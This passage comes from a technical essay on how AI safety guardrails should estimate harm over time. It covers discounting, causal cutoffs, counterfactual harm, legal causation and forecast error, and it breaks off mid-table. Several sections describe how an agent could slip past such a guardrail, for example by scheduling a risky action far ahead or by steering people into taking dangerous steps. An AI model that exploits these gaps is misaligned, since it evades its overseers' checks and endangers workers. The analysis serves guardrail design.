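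For this reason Alur and colleagues can give a learning method that is "probably approximately correct", meaning that it is very likely to find a nearly optimal policy within a number of trials that does not depend on the unknown probabilities. Earlier work had shown that no such method exists for undiscounted safety rules. But they note that a fixed time horizon also makes such learning possible, though it limits what the logic can express. The robustness argument therefore supports limiting how much distant harm counts, but not discounting in particular.

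Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) apply discounting to a guardrail in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*. Their chance constraint requires the probability of having stayed safe so far, averaged over all horizons with weights that shrink by a factor of γ at each step, to be at least 1 − δ. They assign a cost of one when the agent first enters an unsafe state and zero afterwards. Since the agent can incur this cost only once, the expected total cost up to any step equals the probability of harm by that step. Averaging over steps with the same weights shows that the constraint holds exactly when the expected discounted cost is at most δ, so designers can use existing methods for limiting discounted costs.

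Wagener and colleagues' guardrail compares the discounted risk of a proposed action with that of handing control to a backup policy, and it intervenes if the difference exceeds a limit η. If even the backup is sure to fail, no action can look riskier, so the guardrail stops intervening. They see this as an advantage over a limit on the risk itself, which would keep blocking actions even when none was safe.

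They also bound the risk of the whole run. If the risk estimates are accurate or too high, total discounted risk is at most the backup's own estimated risk plus η/(1 − γ). The limit η applies to each decision separately, and 1/(1 − γ) is the number of decisions that count on average. If the plant's agent makes one decision a year with η = 0.1 points, it can add up to 0.5 points of risk at γ = 0.8 and 5 points at γ = 0.98. At γ = 0.999 it can add 100 points, so the bound is useless. A designer who raises γ to give later harm more weight has to lower η to keep the same guarantee.

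### What a single discounted figure can hide

Combining the harm from every date into one discounted number means that safe early years can offset a disastrous later one. At γ = 0.8, a plant that is perfectly safe for 21 years and then certain to kill someone in year 22 has a discounted harm of 0.8^21, or 0.92%. That is lower than the 0.99% for the ordinary plant, which has a 90% chance of running for fifty years without a death.

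Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) use a single condition of this kind in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They describe it as averaged survival over a random horizon rather than safety at every point in time. In their main test, a simulated human body learns to walk. At each step, the program turns any violations, such as striking the ground too hard or straining a knee, into a probability that the run "survives". The condition requires the run to survive to a random stopping time with at least a given probability, and it covers all the kinds of violation together.

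This simplicity has practical value. Averaged over three runs on a body with 90 muscles, the method's best gait matched human walking about as well as a specialised method's did (62.9% against 64.6% of the gait cycle), and it took 21 million simulated steps to get there instead of 90 million. But Milosevic and colleagues warn that their method discourages dangerous actions without forbidding them. They also show that the survival figure can stay the same while the expected total of violations grows without limit. Discounted harm has a related gap because it counts only the first death, so a release that kills one person adds the same amount as one that kills a hundred.

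A discounted goal can rank policies in the opposite order to the goal of never causing harm. Suppose the plant can buy one of two storage tanks. The first has a 1% risk of a fatal leak in its first year and none afterwards. The second has a 0.01% risk every year, indefinitely.

| Tank | Probability that a leak ever kills someone | Discounted harm at γ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% risk in the first year only | 1% | 1.0% |
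| 0.01% risk every year | 100% | 0.5% |

Raising γ above 0.9901 would put the first tank ahead again, but a second tank with an even smaller yearly risk would then be ahead of it. For every γ below one, there is a yearly risk small enough to produce the same result.

Suppose designers must fix a scheme of discounted rewards before anyone knows how likely each event is. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove that, whatever scheme the designers choose, there are probabilities under which the policy that earns the most reward is not the one most likely to achieve the original goal. This holds even if the rewards depend on everything that has happened so far. Their written proof covers the goal of eventually reaching some state, and they say it is easily modified for the goal of never reaching one. Some schemes do preserve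 the best policy if γ is close enough to one, but how close depends on the unknown probabilities.

Preferring the second tank is not obviously a mistake, because its average wait for a fatal leak is 10,000 years, longer than any tank lasts. The theorem shows that keeping discounted harm low is a different goal from preventing all harm, so designers who want to prevent all harm cannot do so by choosing a single fixed γ.

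### Verdicts that reverse as time passes

The discount so far has been *exponential*, meaning that each extra year of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor. Many people instead seem to care much more about today than about next year, but hardly distinguish between year 20 and year 21. A *hyperbolic* discount describes this pattern, for example with a weight of 1/(1 + 0.2k) for harm k years away.

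Suppose that a major repair carries a 2% risk of a fatal release when the crew does it, but removes a 4% risk that would otherwise arise ten years later. Leaving out the background hazard, the guardrail can evaluate this plan at any time before the repair:

| Years until the repair | Net harm, hyperbolic | Net harm, γ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.17 points | −0.85 points |
| 10 | −0.13 points | −1.04 points |
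| 5 | 0 | −1.15 points |
| 0 | +0.67 points | −1.27 points |

The hyperbolic guardrail approves the repair twenty years ahead but blocks it on the day it is due, although nobody has learned anything new. Twenty years ahead, it gives the two risks similar weights, so avoiding the larger one takes priority. On the day, it gives the immediate risk full weight and the later one only a third. By then the plant's operators may have bought the parts and postponed other repairs because they expected this one to go ahead.

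An exponential discount avoids this. With s years to go, the net harm is

γ^s × (2% − 4% × γ^10),

and the passage of time changes only the factor in front, never the sign of the bracket. To avoid such reversals for every possible pair of risks, the ratio between the weights of two dates must depend only on the gap between them, and exponential weights are the only ones with that property. The economist Robert Strotz described the problem for people's spending plans in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955).

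A fixed-length moving horizon is also a non-exponential discount, because it gives outcomes a weight of one up to the cutoff and zero after it. It can also cause a guardrail to reverse its decision, in the other direction. If a guardrail with a fifteen-year horizon checks the repair eight years ahead, it counts the risk in year 8 but not the benefit in year 18, so it blocks the plan. On the day of the repair, both fall within the horizon, so the guardrail allows it.

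An exponential discount does not prevent every reversal if the guardrail has a fixed limit above zero. At γ = 0.8, restarting the line with the worn seal (Action A) adds 0.50 points if the agent does it now, but less than 0.1 points if the agent schedules it for year 9 or later. The agent could therefore get a dangerous restart approved by scheduling it far enough ahead. The guardrail can prevent this by measuring delays from the moment the action takes effect, or by checking every scheduled action again just before the agent carries it out.

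### Whether a later death matters less

A discount that does more than simplify the calculation needs a justification, because it lets the guardrail allow later deaths that it would otherwise prevent. Economists have argued for a century about whether such discounts are justified, mostly in connection with public spending.

A common formula, named after the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, gives the yearly discount rate on consumption as

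r = δ + η × g.

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, and η (not the guardrail's limit above) measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. The product η × g discounts future pounds because they matter less to richer people. This is no reason to think that those people's deaths matter less, so only δ applies to a guardrail whose harm event is a death. δ is the rate of *pure time preference*, a discount on well-being merely because it comes later.

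In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Ramsey himself called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination, though he included a discount rate for it in some of his calculations. Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit make the fuller case in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They ask the reader to imagine dying of cancer at twenty-one because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. A delayed harm is as real when it arrives as an immediate one. At γ = 0.98, one death today has the same weight as about 24,000 deaths in 500 years.

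Market interest rates reflect how people trade their own present against their own future, so they don't show how much risk people may impose on someone else, such as a guard who will be on duty when a liner fails in year 20. One argument for discounting later harm nevertheless relies on these rates as evidence that people prefer the present. William Nordhaus argued along these lines against a very low rate in his 2007 review of the British government's *Stern Review* on climate change, and used a pure time preference of 1.5% a year.

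Another argument for discounting is that giving equal weight to everyone who will ever live would demand enormous sacrifices from people today. Cowen and Parfit answer that a limit on sacrifice should be stated directly, because a discount reduces the weight of distant harms even when preventing them would require almost no sacrifice.

Defenders of discounting can also appeal to special relationships, since people may care more about their children than about remote descendants. Cowen and Parfit accept some such partiality when a government hands out benefits, but not when it inflicts grave harm. For example, a government planning a nuclear test could not justifiably give less weight to the deaths of foreigners from the fallout. This answer fits guardrails especially well, because they are meant to stop an agent from causing harm.

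### Money that grows and rates that nobody knows

The argument from *opportunity cost* starts from the fact that money can earn a return. At 5% a year, a plant that will owe £1 million in twenty years can cover the debt by investing about £377,000 today. A later cost therefore takes less money to cover now, and by analogy a later harm might seem smaller.

Cowen and Parfit reply that this is a reason to discount money but not deaths. The investment makes later compensation cheaper, but it does not make the injury less serious, and it helps nobody unless someone sets the money aside. If the plant does put money in a fund to replace the liner in year 15, a good predictor will take the fund into account and give a lower probability of a release. The probability then already includes the benefit, so the guardrail does not need to discount for it.

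Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin made a stronger version of the argument in *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects* (1983), where they showed that discounting costs but not lives leads to a paradox. If a health programme could save as many lives for the same price next year, waiting would always look better, because the money would grow in the meantime. The same would be true every year, so the programme would never start. This is a serious problem for an agency that has to decide when to spend its budget. A guardrail only allows or blocks an action, so it never has to compare a life saved now with several lives that the same money could save later.

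Even those who accept a discount may not know the right rate. Martin Weitzman's *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998) argues for averaging the weights that the possible rates give to a date, rather than the rates themselves. Suppose the designers think γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.98 are equally likely to be right. Harm in year 20 would have a weight of 1.4% under the first and 68% under the second, for an average of 35%. Averaging the two factors instead would give γ = 0.89 and a weight of 11%. At still later dates, γ = 0.8 contributes almost nothing, so the average weight shrinks each year by nearly the same proportion as it would if γ were 0.98.

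Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that a seemingly equivalent calculation, using future rather than present value, favours the highest rate instead. He and Weitzman resolved the conflict in a 2010 paper, *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted When Discount Rates Are Uncertain?*, concluding that the long-run rate should decline towards its lowest possible value. For the corroding liner, the two figures for added harm average 1.5 points, so the guardrail blocks it even if the lower discount has only an even chance of being right.

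Weitzman's argument concerns returns on investment. It gives designers a way to combine possible discount rates but doesn't show that any of them applies to deaths. Combining rates this way also brings back the problem of reversals, because an average of exponential weights is not itself exponential. If γ is the chance that the plant stays open each year, a guardrail can avoid these reversals by updating its probabilities for γ. Each year the plant stays open is evidence for the higher γ, and after twenty years the probability that γ is 0.98 has risen from 50% to about 98%. A guardrail that instead starts each day from the original 50% may reverse its earlier verdicts.

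### Counting the same uncertainty twice

The *Stern Review* (2006) agrees with Ramsey that well-being matters just as much when it comes later. It still uses a δ of 0.1% a year, because humanity might not survive to experience the later benefits and harms. This rate implies about a 90% chance of surviving a century. It corresponds to a γ of roughly 0.999, with an effective horizon of 1,000 years. At this γ, the guardrail's verdicts on all five actions are the same as at 0.98.

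This is the random stopping time again, but here the lottery represents real events that could prevent the later harm. If humanity has died out by year 15, or if the plant has closed and a crew has removed the waste, the liner cannot kill anyone in year 20. Of the justifications for a discount, this one best fits a probability-of-harm question.

It also shows why a guardrail usually should not apply the discount. The predictor estimates how likely the liner is to kill someone, and a death in year 20 can happen only if the waste is still there and someone is alive to breathe the fumes. If the predictor is calibrated, meaning that its 5% forecasts come true 5% of the time, its estimate already accounts for both conditions. A guardrail that then discounts the estimate for the same reasons counts them twice.

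Counting the chance of closure twice can change a verdict. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the plant closes and a crew removes all the waste. A predictor that accounts for this estimates that the liner adds 0.64 percentage points to the probability of a fatal release, and the guardrail blocks it. If the guardrail also multiplies later harm by 0.9 a year because the plant might close, the combined factor is 0.81 a year. The added harm falls to 0.09 percentage points, and the guardrail allows the liner.

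Cowen and Parfit make a similar objection to discounting for uncertainty in general. Forecasts about the distant future are often less reliable, but that is a reason to discount an outcome for being improbable, not for being late. Some distant outcomes are nearly certain. For example, some radioactive waste will still be dangerous in 10,000 years, but discounting by date to account for uncertainty would treat that danger as highly uncertain.

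A discount for closure is legitimate if the predictor leaves closure out, as an engineering model does when it assumes that the plant runs forever. The designers can then apply the discount once, and they should base it on evidence about how long such plants stay open, not on a general view about the future. The stopping time must also be independent of the action. If the action makes closure more likely, a fixed γ gives the wrong answer, and the predictor has to model closure directly.

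A discount also does not correct a predictor that is poorly calibrated about distant events. Such a predictor may underestimate the chance of the liner failing as easily as overestimate it, and a discount can only lower the estimate.

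## Counting harm only along short causal chains

Time cutoffs and discounts can both allow the corroding liner (Action B) because its harm comes late, even though the agent's decision leads to the death through chemistry alone. A causal cutoff counts harm in full, however late it comes, if the action causes it directly enough, and excludes harm caused less directly.

*Causal distance* is a measure of how many steps or independent choices lie between an action and a harm. To measure it, designers start from a causal graph, which has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. There are three common ideas of what "direct enough" could mean:

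- *Link count.* Find the shortest chain of arrows from the action to the harm, and count the harm only if the chain has at most L arrows.
- *Choice count.* List the choices that people make after the action, treating an order and the act of obeying it as one choice. Assume that everyone makes a default choice, such as following the plant's procedures. Count the harm only if it can still happen when at most k choices depart from the default. At k = 0, this is a cutoff at the first later human choice.
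- *Path strength.* For each arrow, estimate how much the cause raises the probability of the effect. Multiply these figures along the chain, and ignore the chain if the product is below a limit s.

### The same chain with three variables and with thirty

An engineer might describe the danger from the liner like this:

store waste → liner corrodes through → guard dies

This chain has two arrows. A more careful engineer might add the thickness of the liner at the end of each year and the way the fumes kill the guard:

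store waste → thickness after year 1 → … → thickness after year 20 → hole → leak → pool on the floor → fumes → fumes in the yard → guard breathes fumes → fluid in the lungs → low oxygen → guard dies

The second graph has 30 variables and 29 arrows, but the liner, the date and the 5% risk are the same. With a limit of five links, the guardrail counts the death in the first graph but excludes it in the second. An agent could make any proposal look safer by describing it in more detail. Because the measurements are yearly, the limit on links also acts as a time limit. At L = 15, the guardrail would count a failure in year 6 but exclude one in year 7.

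Two causal graphs of the same events can both be right, even if one includes more variables. In *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock write that "Nature does not provide a uniquely correct set of variables." If lightning starts a forest fire, a modeller can add a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire. The chain gets longer, but the lightning is still a cause. They suggest that adding variables changes what counts as a cause only if it creates new paths through the graph.

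Adding variables to a causal model can change which events count as causes. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it first. In a model that records only the throws and the broken bottle, both throws are causes. If the modeller adds variables for whose rock hits, only Suzy's throw remains a cause. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014), Halpern constructs an infinite sequence of increasingly detailed models in which the same event alternates between being a cause and not being one.

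Designers could require a standard level of detail. But a predictor like the Scientist AI weighs many theories, and two theories that agree on the liner's risk may describe it with different numbers of variables.

Path strength avoids this problem. Suppose that storing the waste raises the probability of a corroded liner from 0 to 10%, and that a corroded liner raises the probability of a death from 0 to 50%. The strength of the chain is 10% × 50%, or 5%. For a chain of yes-or-no variables X₁ to Xₙ in which each depends only on the one before,

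P(Xₙ | do X₁) − P(Xₙ | do not X₁) = δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δₙ₋₁,

where δᵢ is the amount by which Xᵢ raises the probability of the next variable. Inserting another such variable replaces one δ with two that have the same product, so the level of detail doesn't matter.

However, this product is the excess risk that runs along the chain. A limit on path strength is therefore an ordinary risk limit applied to each chain separately, and many weak chains can each pass it. If each year without proper inspections (Action C) counts as its own chain, it adds 0.05 percentage points of risk, which is below a limit of 0.1 points, but fifty such years add 2.2 points.

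The legal philosopher Michael Moore argues in *Causation and Responsibility* (2009) that causation itself weakens along a chain. A designer could apply this idea by multiplying the risk by 0.9 for each arrow, but the result would again depend on how detailed the graph is. The liner's 5% risk would count as 4.1% in the short graph and 0.2% in the long one.

### Would the harm have happened anyway?

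In a *structural causal model*, each variable in the graph also has an equation that gives its value from its direct causes and from background factors outside the model. To find an action's effect, one changes the action, holds the background factors fixed and recalculates everything downstream. If the harm disappears, it would not have happened but for the action. This is the *but-for test*, which Halpern and Hitchcock call perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases.

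The but-for test doesn't measure the length of a causal chain. The guard would have lived if the waste hadn't been stored. If inspections are cut and a worker dies because of an error that an inspection would have caught, that worker would also have lived without the cut.

The but-for test also fails if something else would have caused the same harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a man who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. He would have died anyway, so the test implies that the heart attack did him no harm. The same problem makes sabotage at the plant look harmless over very long horizons.

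Beckers and colleagues solve this problem by letting the test hold other variables at their actual values. The cannonball did not in fact kill the man. If one holds that fixed and removes the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack was a cause. Under their definition, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below a default level of well-being in place of a better one.

This definition gives a yes or no for a particular model and course of events. A guardrail could use it to determine whether an action is among the causes of a death, but not whether the action is close enough to count. The answer also depends on which options the modeller includes. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, and its passenger, Bob, is injured. If the car could only hit the fence or the other car, it harmed Bob but spared him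 something worse. Bob says that he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him. In a model that includes that option, the car can't be excused on the grounds that it spared him something worse. Beckers and colleagues do not expect there to be one correct model.

### Following only some of the paths

A *path-specific effect*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined in 2001, is closer to a cutoff. A change in the action spreads only along chosen arrows, while the other arrows carry the values they would have had without the change.

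Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, separate direct harm from total harm. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them, Alice's total harm is zero, because Bob would have lost the clubs anyway. Her direct harm is the loss of the clubs, because it is calculated with Eve's action held fixed. Eve did not actually steal the clubs, so Bob would have kept them if Alice had not taken them. Richens and colleagues count only causal paths that do not pass through other agents' actions when they measure how harmful an action is in itself.

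This helps with the agent that restarts a line with a worn seal because a tired operator would otherwise do it less safely. When the arrow from the agent to the operator is blocked, the full 0.5% risk still counts against the agent.

The path-specific measure gives a different result for the cut in inspections than the choice count at k = 0, though it looks like a formal version of that count. The cut stops the plant from catching operators' errors but does not make operators commit more of them, so the path from the cut to an uncaught error to a release contains no human choice. The path-specific measure therefore counts all the added risk. To leave that risk out, the predictor has to assume that operators make no errors, as the choice count does. A designer who asks for harm "not caused through other people" has to say which measure she means.

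Richens and colleagues leave the choice of paths to whoever asks the question, and they show with two stories why the model doesn't determine it. In the first, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which prevents a better thief from stealing $2. In the second, someone shoots Bob painlessly before a torturer can kill him slowly. The same equations describe both stories, but most people would say the thief harmed Bob and the shooter did not. They therefore use direct harm for the first story and total harm for the second.

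Beckers and colleagues object that modellers who can freely choose the paths can adjust the result to suit themselves. Richens and colleagues answer that the rival definition finds harm where there is none. They imagine an officer who does not try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier during a rescue, and another shoots him because there is no rescue. The definition of Beckers and colleagues may hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire. A rescue would then have worked, so under that definition the officer harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died either way. Both objections have merit, so whoever designs a guardrail must decide in advance which other people's actions to hold fixed.

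*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, removes chosen causal paths from an agent's training objective. If the agent gets no credit for results that it achieves by changing people's choices, it has no incentive to manipulate them to get those results. But a guardrail that leaves out the same paths no longer detects when an agent does manipulate people.

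### Harms that benefits do not cancel

Excess risk subtracts the deaths an action prevents from the deaths it causes. Richens and colleagues separate the two. In their example, half of all patients with a disease die without treatment. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both, 80% of patients survive, but the first treatment kills nobody. Half of the patients killed by the second would have lived without it, so its *counterfactual harm* is 10% of all patients.

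The same calculation applies to the new valve (Action E). Suppose it prevents half of the releases that would have happened with the old valve and causes none after the work is finished. Over ten years, the replacement has a 0.29% probability of causing a death that would not otherwise have happened and a 0.98% probability of preventing one. The difference is the excess risk of −0.69 points found earlier. A guardrail that blocks any action with counterfactual harm of 0.1 points or more would block the valve, even though it prevents more than three deaths for each one it causes. Richens and colleagues avoid such results by weighing harm against benefit, with harm counting 1 + λ times as much. The guardrail would then allow the valve for any λ up to about 2.3.

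Bengio and colleagues do not choose between these accounts in their 2024 paper, and their guardrail could use either. But a causal definition makes the predictor harder to check. The plant's records can show whether someone died within ten years, but not whether that person would have lived if the agent had acted differently. Richens and colleagues note that estimating such probabilities requires a causal model as well as data.

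### Degree of responsibility

Responsibility can come in degrees even if causation does not. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), define the degree of responsibility of a cause as

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the harm depends on this cause alone. This k is unrelated to the limit in the choice count. If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, each supporter could have changed the result, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other voters must change sides before any one vote matters, and each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure roughly matches the way people assign responsibility.

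The measure falls as k rises, but k counts alternative causes rather than steps, so a cutoff on it would not limit the length of the causal chain. If the liner alone kills the guard, storing the waste has a responsibility of 1, however many variables the graph has. If a worker dies because an inspection was not done, the cut in inspections also has a responsibility of 1. The measure therefore cannot distinguish B from C.

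Using degree of responsibility to discount harm could be dangerous. Suppose the agent stores waste behind six bad liners that all fail at once, and the fumes from any one would kill the guard. Each decision then has a responsibility of 1/6. A guardrail that scaled each harm by this figure would become more permissive as the agent added more bad liners.

The measure can also depend on the model. Suzy's throw has a responsibility of 1/2 in the simple model of the broken bottle and 1 in the detailed one. If the modeller rules out cases in which Billy, who has perfect aim, throws and misses, the responsibility in the detailed model drops back to 1/2.

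Chockler and Halpern define *blame* as the expected degree of responsibility, given what someone knew before acting. Suppose one rifle in a firing squad of ten has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The person who fires the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have none, but if each rifle is equally likely to be the loaded one, each person has a degree of blame of 1/10. Blame is closer to what a guardrail needs because it averages over possible worlds before the event. For the liner, the degree of blame is 5% × 1, which is again the ordinary probability.

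### What a cutoff at the first human choice does to the five actions

Suppose the guardrail uses the choice count at k = 0, has no time limit, and blocks any action that directly raises the risk of harm by at least 0.1 percentage points.

| Action | Later human choice needed for the harm | Risk that counts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, restart with a worn seal | none | 0.50 points | blocked |
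| B, waste behind a corroding liner | none | 5.0 points | blocked |
| C, fewer inspections | an operator's error | 0 | allowed |
| D, stationery | no added harm | 0 | allowed |
| E, new valve | none | 0.30 points | blocked |

The causal cutoff reverses the ten-year limit's verdicts on B and C. It counts the liner's risk, which lies beyond the ten years, and ignores the risk from fewer inspections, which begins immediately. It also blocks the valve because it counts the direct harm of the work but not the releases the valve prevents. Counting those releases too would require a time period over which to add them up.

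Whether the guardrail allows the liner depends on what people do by default. Someone could inspect it and replace it at any time in the twenty years. If the plant's procedures require this in year 15 and the default is that everyone follows them, the liner can kill only if somebody neglects a duty. That neglect counts as a human choice, so the guardrail allows the liner. People have a similar chance to prevent almost every slow physical harm, so how the guardrail treats omissions can determine how many delayed harms it counts.

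Raising k to 1 brings the inspections back, because a single operator's error is enough for a release. But with no time limit, the cumulative probability from the extra hazard of 0.05% a year approaches 100%. The same happens at k = 0 with any constant physical hazard, such as a storage tank that may leak in any year. A causal cutoff can work without a time horizon only if the total direct risk is limited, as with the liner's one-time 5%.

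A cutoff at k = 0 would ignore all harm that passes through a human choice, including any harm a chatbot's users do with its answers. It would also ignore the harm studied in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024), where software suggests a set of possible answers to a human expert. The software does harm when an expert who would have been right alone makes a wrong prediction with its help. The paper's method searches for settings that keep the average harm of this kind below a chosen limit.

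### How courts limit liability

Courts face a similar problem, because almost every injury has causes stretching back indefinitely. They usually ask first whether the defendant's conduct was a cause at all. One refined version of this question is the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, which defines a cause as a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this test with structural models. Courts then ask whether the cause was close enough to the injury to justify liability. Lawyers traditionally call this *proximate cause*, but courts do not decide it by counting the steps between the conduct and the injury.

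In *Scott v Shepherd* (1773), a man threw a lit firework into a crowded English market. Two people in turn threw it away to protect themselves and their goods, and it exploded in a third person's face. The court held the first man liable despite the two later throws.

English courts later based liability on whether the harm was a direct result of the defendant's act. In the *Polemis* case of 1921, a worker dropped a plank into a ship's hold, causing a spark that ignited petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Nobody could have expected a plank to start a fire, but the Court of Appeal imposed liability because the fire was a direct result. In 1961 the Privy Council rejected this test in the *Wagon Mound* case, which concerned a fire in oil spilled in Sydney Harbour. It held that defendants should pay only for the kind of damage a reasonable person would have foreseen.

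The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, avoids the term "proximate cause" where it can. It limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In one of its examples, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her toe. Handing over the gun was careless because she might have shot someone, not because the gun was heavy, so the hunter is not liable for the broken toe even though the causal chain is very short.

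This risk standard also covers many intervening acts. If conduct is careless because someone else might make a mistake, that mistake does not end liability. A plant inspects its equipment partly to catch operators' errors, so a death from an uncaught error is one of the harms that make cutting inspections careless. The risk standard would therefore count C.

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argue instead that the causal chain is normally broken by another person's free, deliberate and informed act intended to bring about the harm, but not by a mistake, a reflex or an act under threat. A tired operator who opens the wrong valve has made a mistake, so this account also keeps C. It excludes a case in which the operator reads about the reduced inspections and uses them to poison a colleague.

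Judgements about what is normal may explain part of this practice. In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), Halpern and Hitchcock extend the structural model with a ranking of situations by how normal they are. Their test considers an alternative only if it is at least as normal as what happened. If regular inspections are the plant's norm, the alternative in which they continue qualifies, and the cut counts as a cause. They also cite experiments in which people were more likely to call an action a cause if they thought it was wrong or if it broke a policy.

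A guardrail cannot simply adopt these rules. Courts decide who should pay after an injury has happened, when they can consider one chain of events in detail. A guardrail has to act before anyone knows which chain will occur.

### Choices that a capable system can foresee

The strongest objection to a cutoff at human choices is that a capable system can predict those choices and rely on them. If the guardrail blocks the agent from opening a dangerous valve, the agent could give a tanker driver the wrong valve number, or put the least experienced operator on the night shift. The harm would then depend on a person's choice, so it would not count. As with a time cutoff, this can happen without intent to harm, because an agent searching for the most efficient permitted plan will tend to find plans in which people take the dangerous steps.

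Defenders of the cutoff can reply that a human choice should not break the chain if the action makes that choice predictable. The law treats foreseeable mistakes the same way, but "predictable" can mean two things.

It might mean that the action makes the choice more likely. If the wrong number raises the chance that the driver opens the wrong valve from 1% to 40%, the chain stays intact and the guardrail counts the harm. This version catches manipulation. It still allows the cut in inspections, because the cut makes errors more dangerous but no more frequent.

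Alternatively, it might mean that the choice is likely in absolute terms, say at least 50%. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that an operator makes a serious error that only an inspection would have caught, and that 1% of these errors kill someone. This gives the 0.05 points a year that C adds. The probability of such an error passes 50% after fourteen years, so the same choice breaks the chain at a one-year horizon but not at a fourteen-year horizon. The probability also depends on how specifically the choice is described. Some operator may be almost certain to make some error this year, but a particular operator is very unlikely to open a particular valve on a particular Tuesday.

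Either way, the predictor has to estimate how likely people are to act in certain ways, which the cutoff was supposed to make unnecessary. Once it has that estimate, it can calculate the risk directly:

P(harm through the choice) = P(choice | action) × P(harm | choice, action).

The 50% test then only discards some of the results. It includes a choice that is 60% likely and kills someone 1% of the time, but excludes one that is 1% likely and kills someone 60% of the time, although both carry a 0.6% risk of death. Removing the test leaves the ordinary probability of harm, which needs a horizon.

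The law's concern for free and deliberate choices is harder to reduce to probability. People may reasonably think that a poisoner, and not the publisher of a chemistry textbook, is responsible for a murder, even if the publisher could predict that some reader would misuse the book. A guardrail can still allow the textbook without a causal cutoff, because one more copy adds almost nothing to anyone's risk if the same information is already in every library. But if the agent proposes to send a stranger instructions that are available nowhere else, the action isn't safe just because the stranger is free to ignore them.

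## How prediction error grows with the horizon

A fifty-year horizon gives the right verdict on all five actions at the chemical plant, but only if the predictor's estimate of every hazard is exact. Real predictors make errors, and a small error in each year's forecast can grow into a large one over fifty years.

### From one step to many

Suppose the predictor has a model of how the plant changes from one year to the next. The *total variation distance* between the model's probabilities for next year and the true ones is the largest gap between them for any event. If this distance is at most ε = 0.001, the model's probability for any event next year is within 0.1 percentage points of the true one.

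Let e_k be the model's largest error, over all the states the plant could be in, when it estimates the probability of harm within k years. The model gets its k-year estimate by averaging its (k − 1)-year estimates over the possible states next year. Wrong weights on those states add an error of at most ε, and the (k − 1)-year estimates bring in an error of at most e_{k−1}. So

e_k ≤ ε + e_{k−1}.

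With no years left there is nothing to get wrong, so e₀ is zero and

e_T ≤ T × ε.

Over fifty years this allows an error of 5 points, fifty times the 0.1-point limit on excess risk.

The real error can come close to this bound. If the model puts the plant's yearly hazard at 0.3% instead of 0.2%, its fifty-year probability is 13.9% instead of 9.5%, which is 4.4 percentage points too high. If each year's estimate were equally likely to be 0.1 points too high or too low, independently of the others, most of the errors would cancel, and the fifty-year probability would typically be off by about 0.6 points. But a model that is wrong about how seals age will probably make the same error every year.

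To guarantee an error below 0.1 points over fifty years, ε would have to be below one in 50,000, or below about one in 18 million with daily steps. The bound also assumes that ε holds in every state the plant might reach. Learned models are usually less accurate in unfamiliar situations, and a longer forecast is more likely to include one, such as a new owner or a new product.

A predictor can avoid adding up yearly errors by estimating the fifty-year probability directly, but it then needs evidence about what happens to plants over fifty years, which is scarce.

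### When a baseline cancels the error

Comparing with a baseline removes any error that affects both sides equally. If the model overestimates the plant's hazard by 0.1 points a year whether or not the agent restarts the line with the worn seal (Action A), it overestimates the total risk over fifty years by 4.4 points. That error almost disappears from the excess risk, which the model puts at 0.43 points instead of 0.45. More of the error remains in log-odds, where the model puts the rise at 0.035 instead of 0.051, because the change in log-odds depends on the background risk.

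Errors about the action itself do not cancel. Suppose the model wrongly concludes that ordering stationery (Action D) raises the yearly hazard by 0.0025 points, or one in 40,000. This error makes no difference at a one-year horizon, but over fifty years it adds up to 0.11 points, and the guardrail blocks the order. The problem is worst for actions with lasting effects, such as cutting inspections (Action C), because any error about the yearly effect counts again every year.

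Random error can also remain after the subtraction. If the predictor simulates the plant 10,000 times with the action and 10,000 times without it, the estimated fifty-year difference is typically off by about 0.4 points by chance. Using the same random events in both sets of simulations reduces this error to about 0.07 points for the worn seal and to zero for the stationery. A language model that answers the two questions separately has no such safeguard unless its designers make it reason about both cases together.

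### Why caution becomes stricter with length

The cautious rule, which uses the highest harm probability among the plausible theories, also behaves differently at long horizons. Suppose the plant's records leave two theories, one with a yearly hazard of 0.2% and a probability of 95%, and the other with a yearly hazard of 2% and a probability of 5%. The rule keeps both if α is 0.05 or lower.

| Horizon | Average over both theories | Cautious rule |
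|---|---|---|
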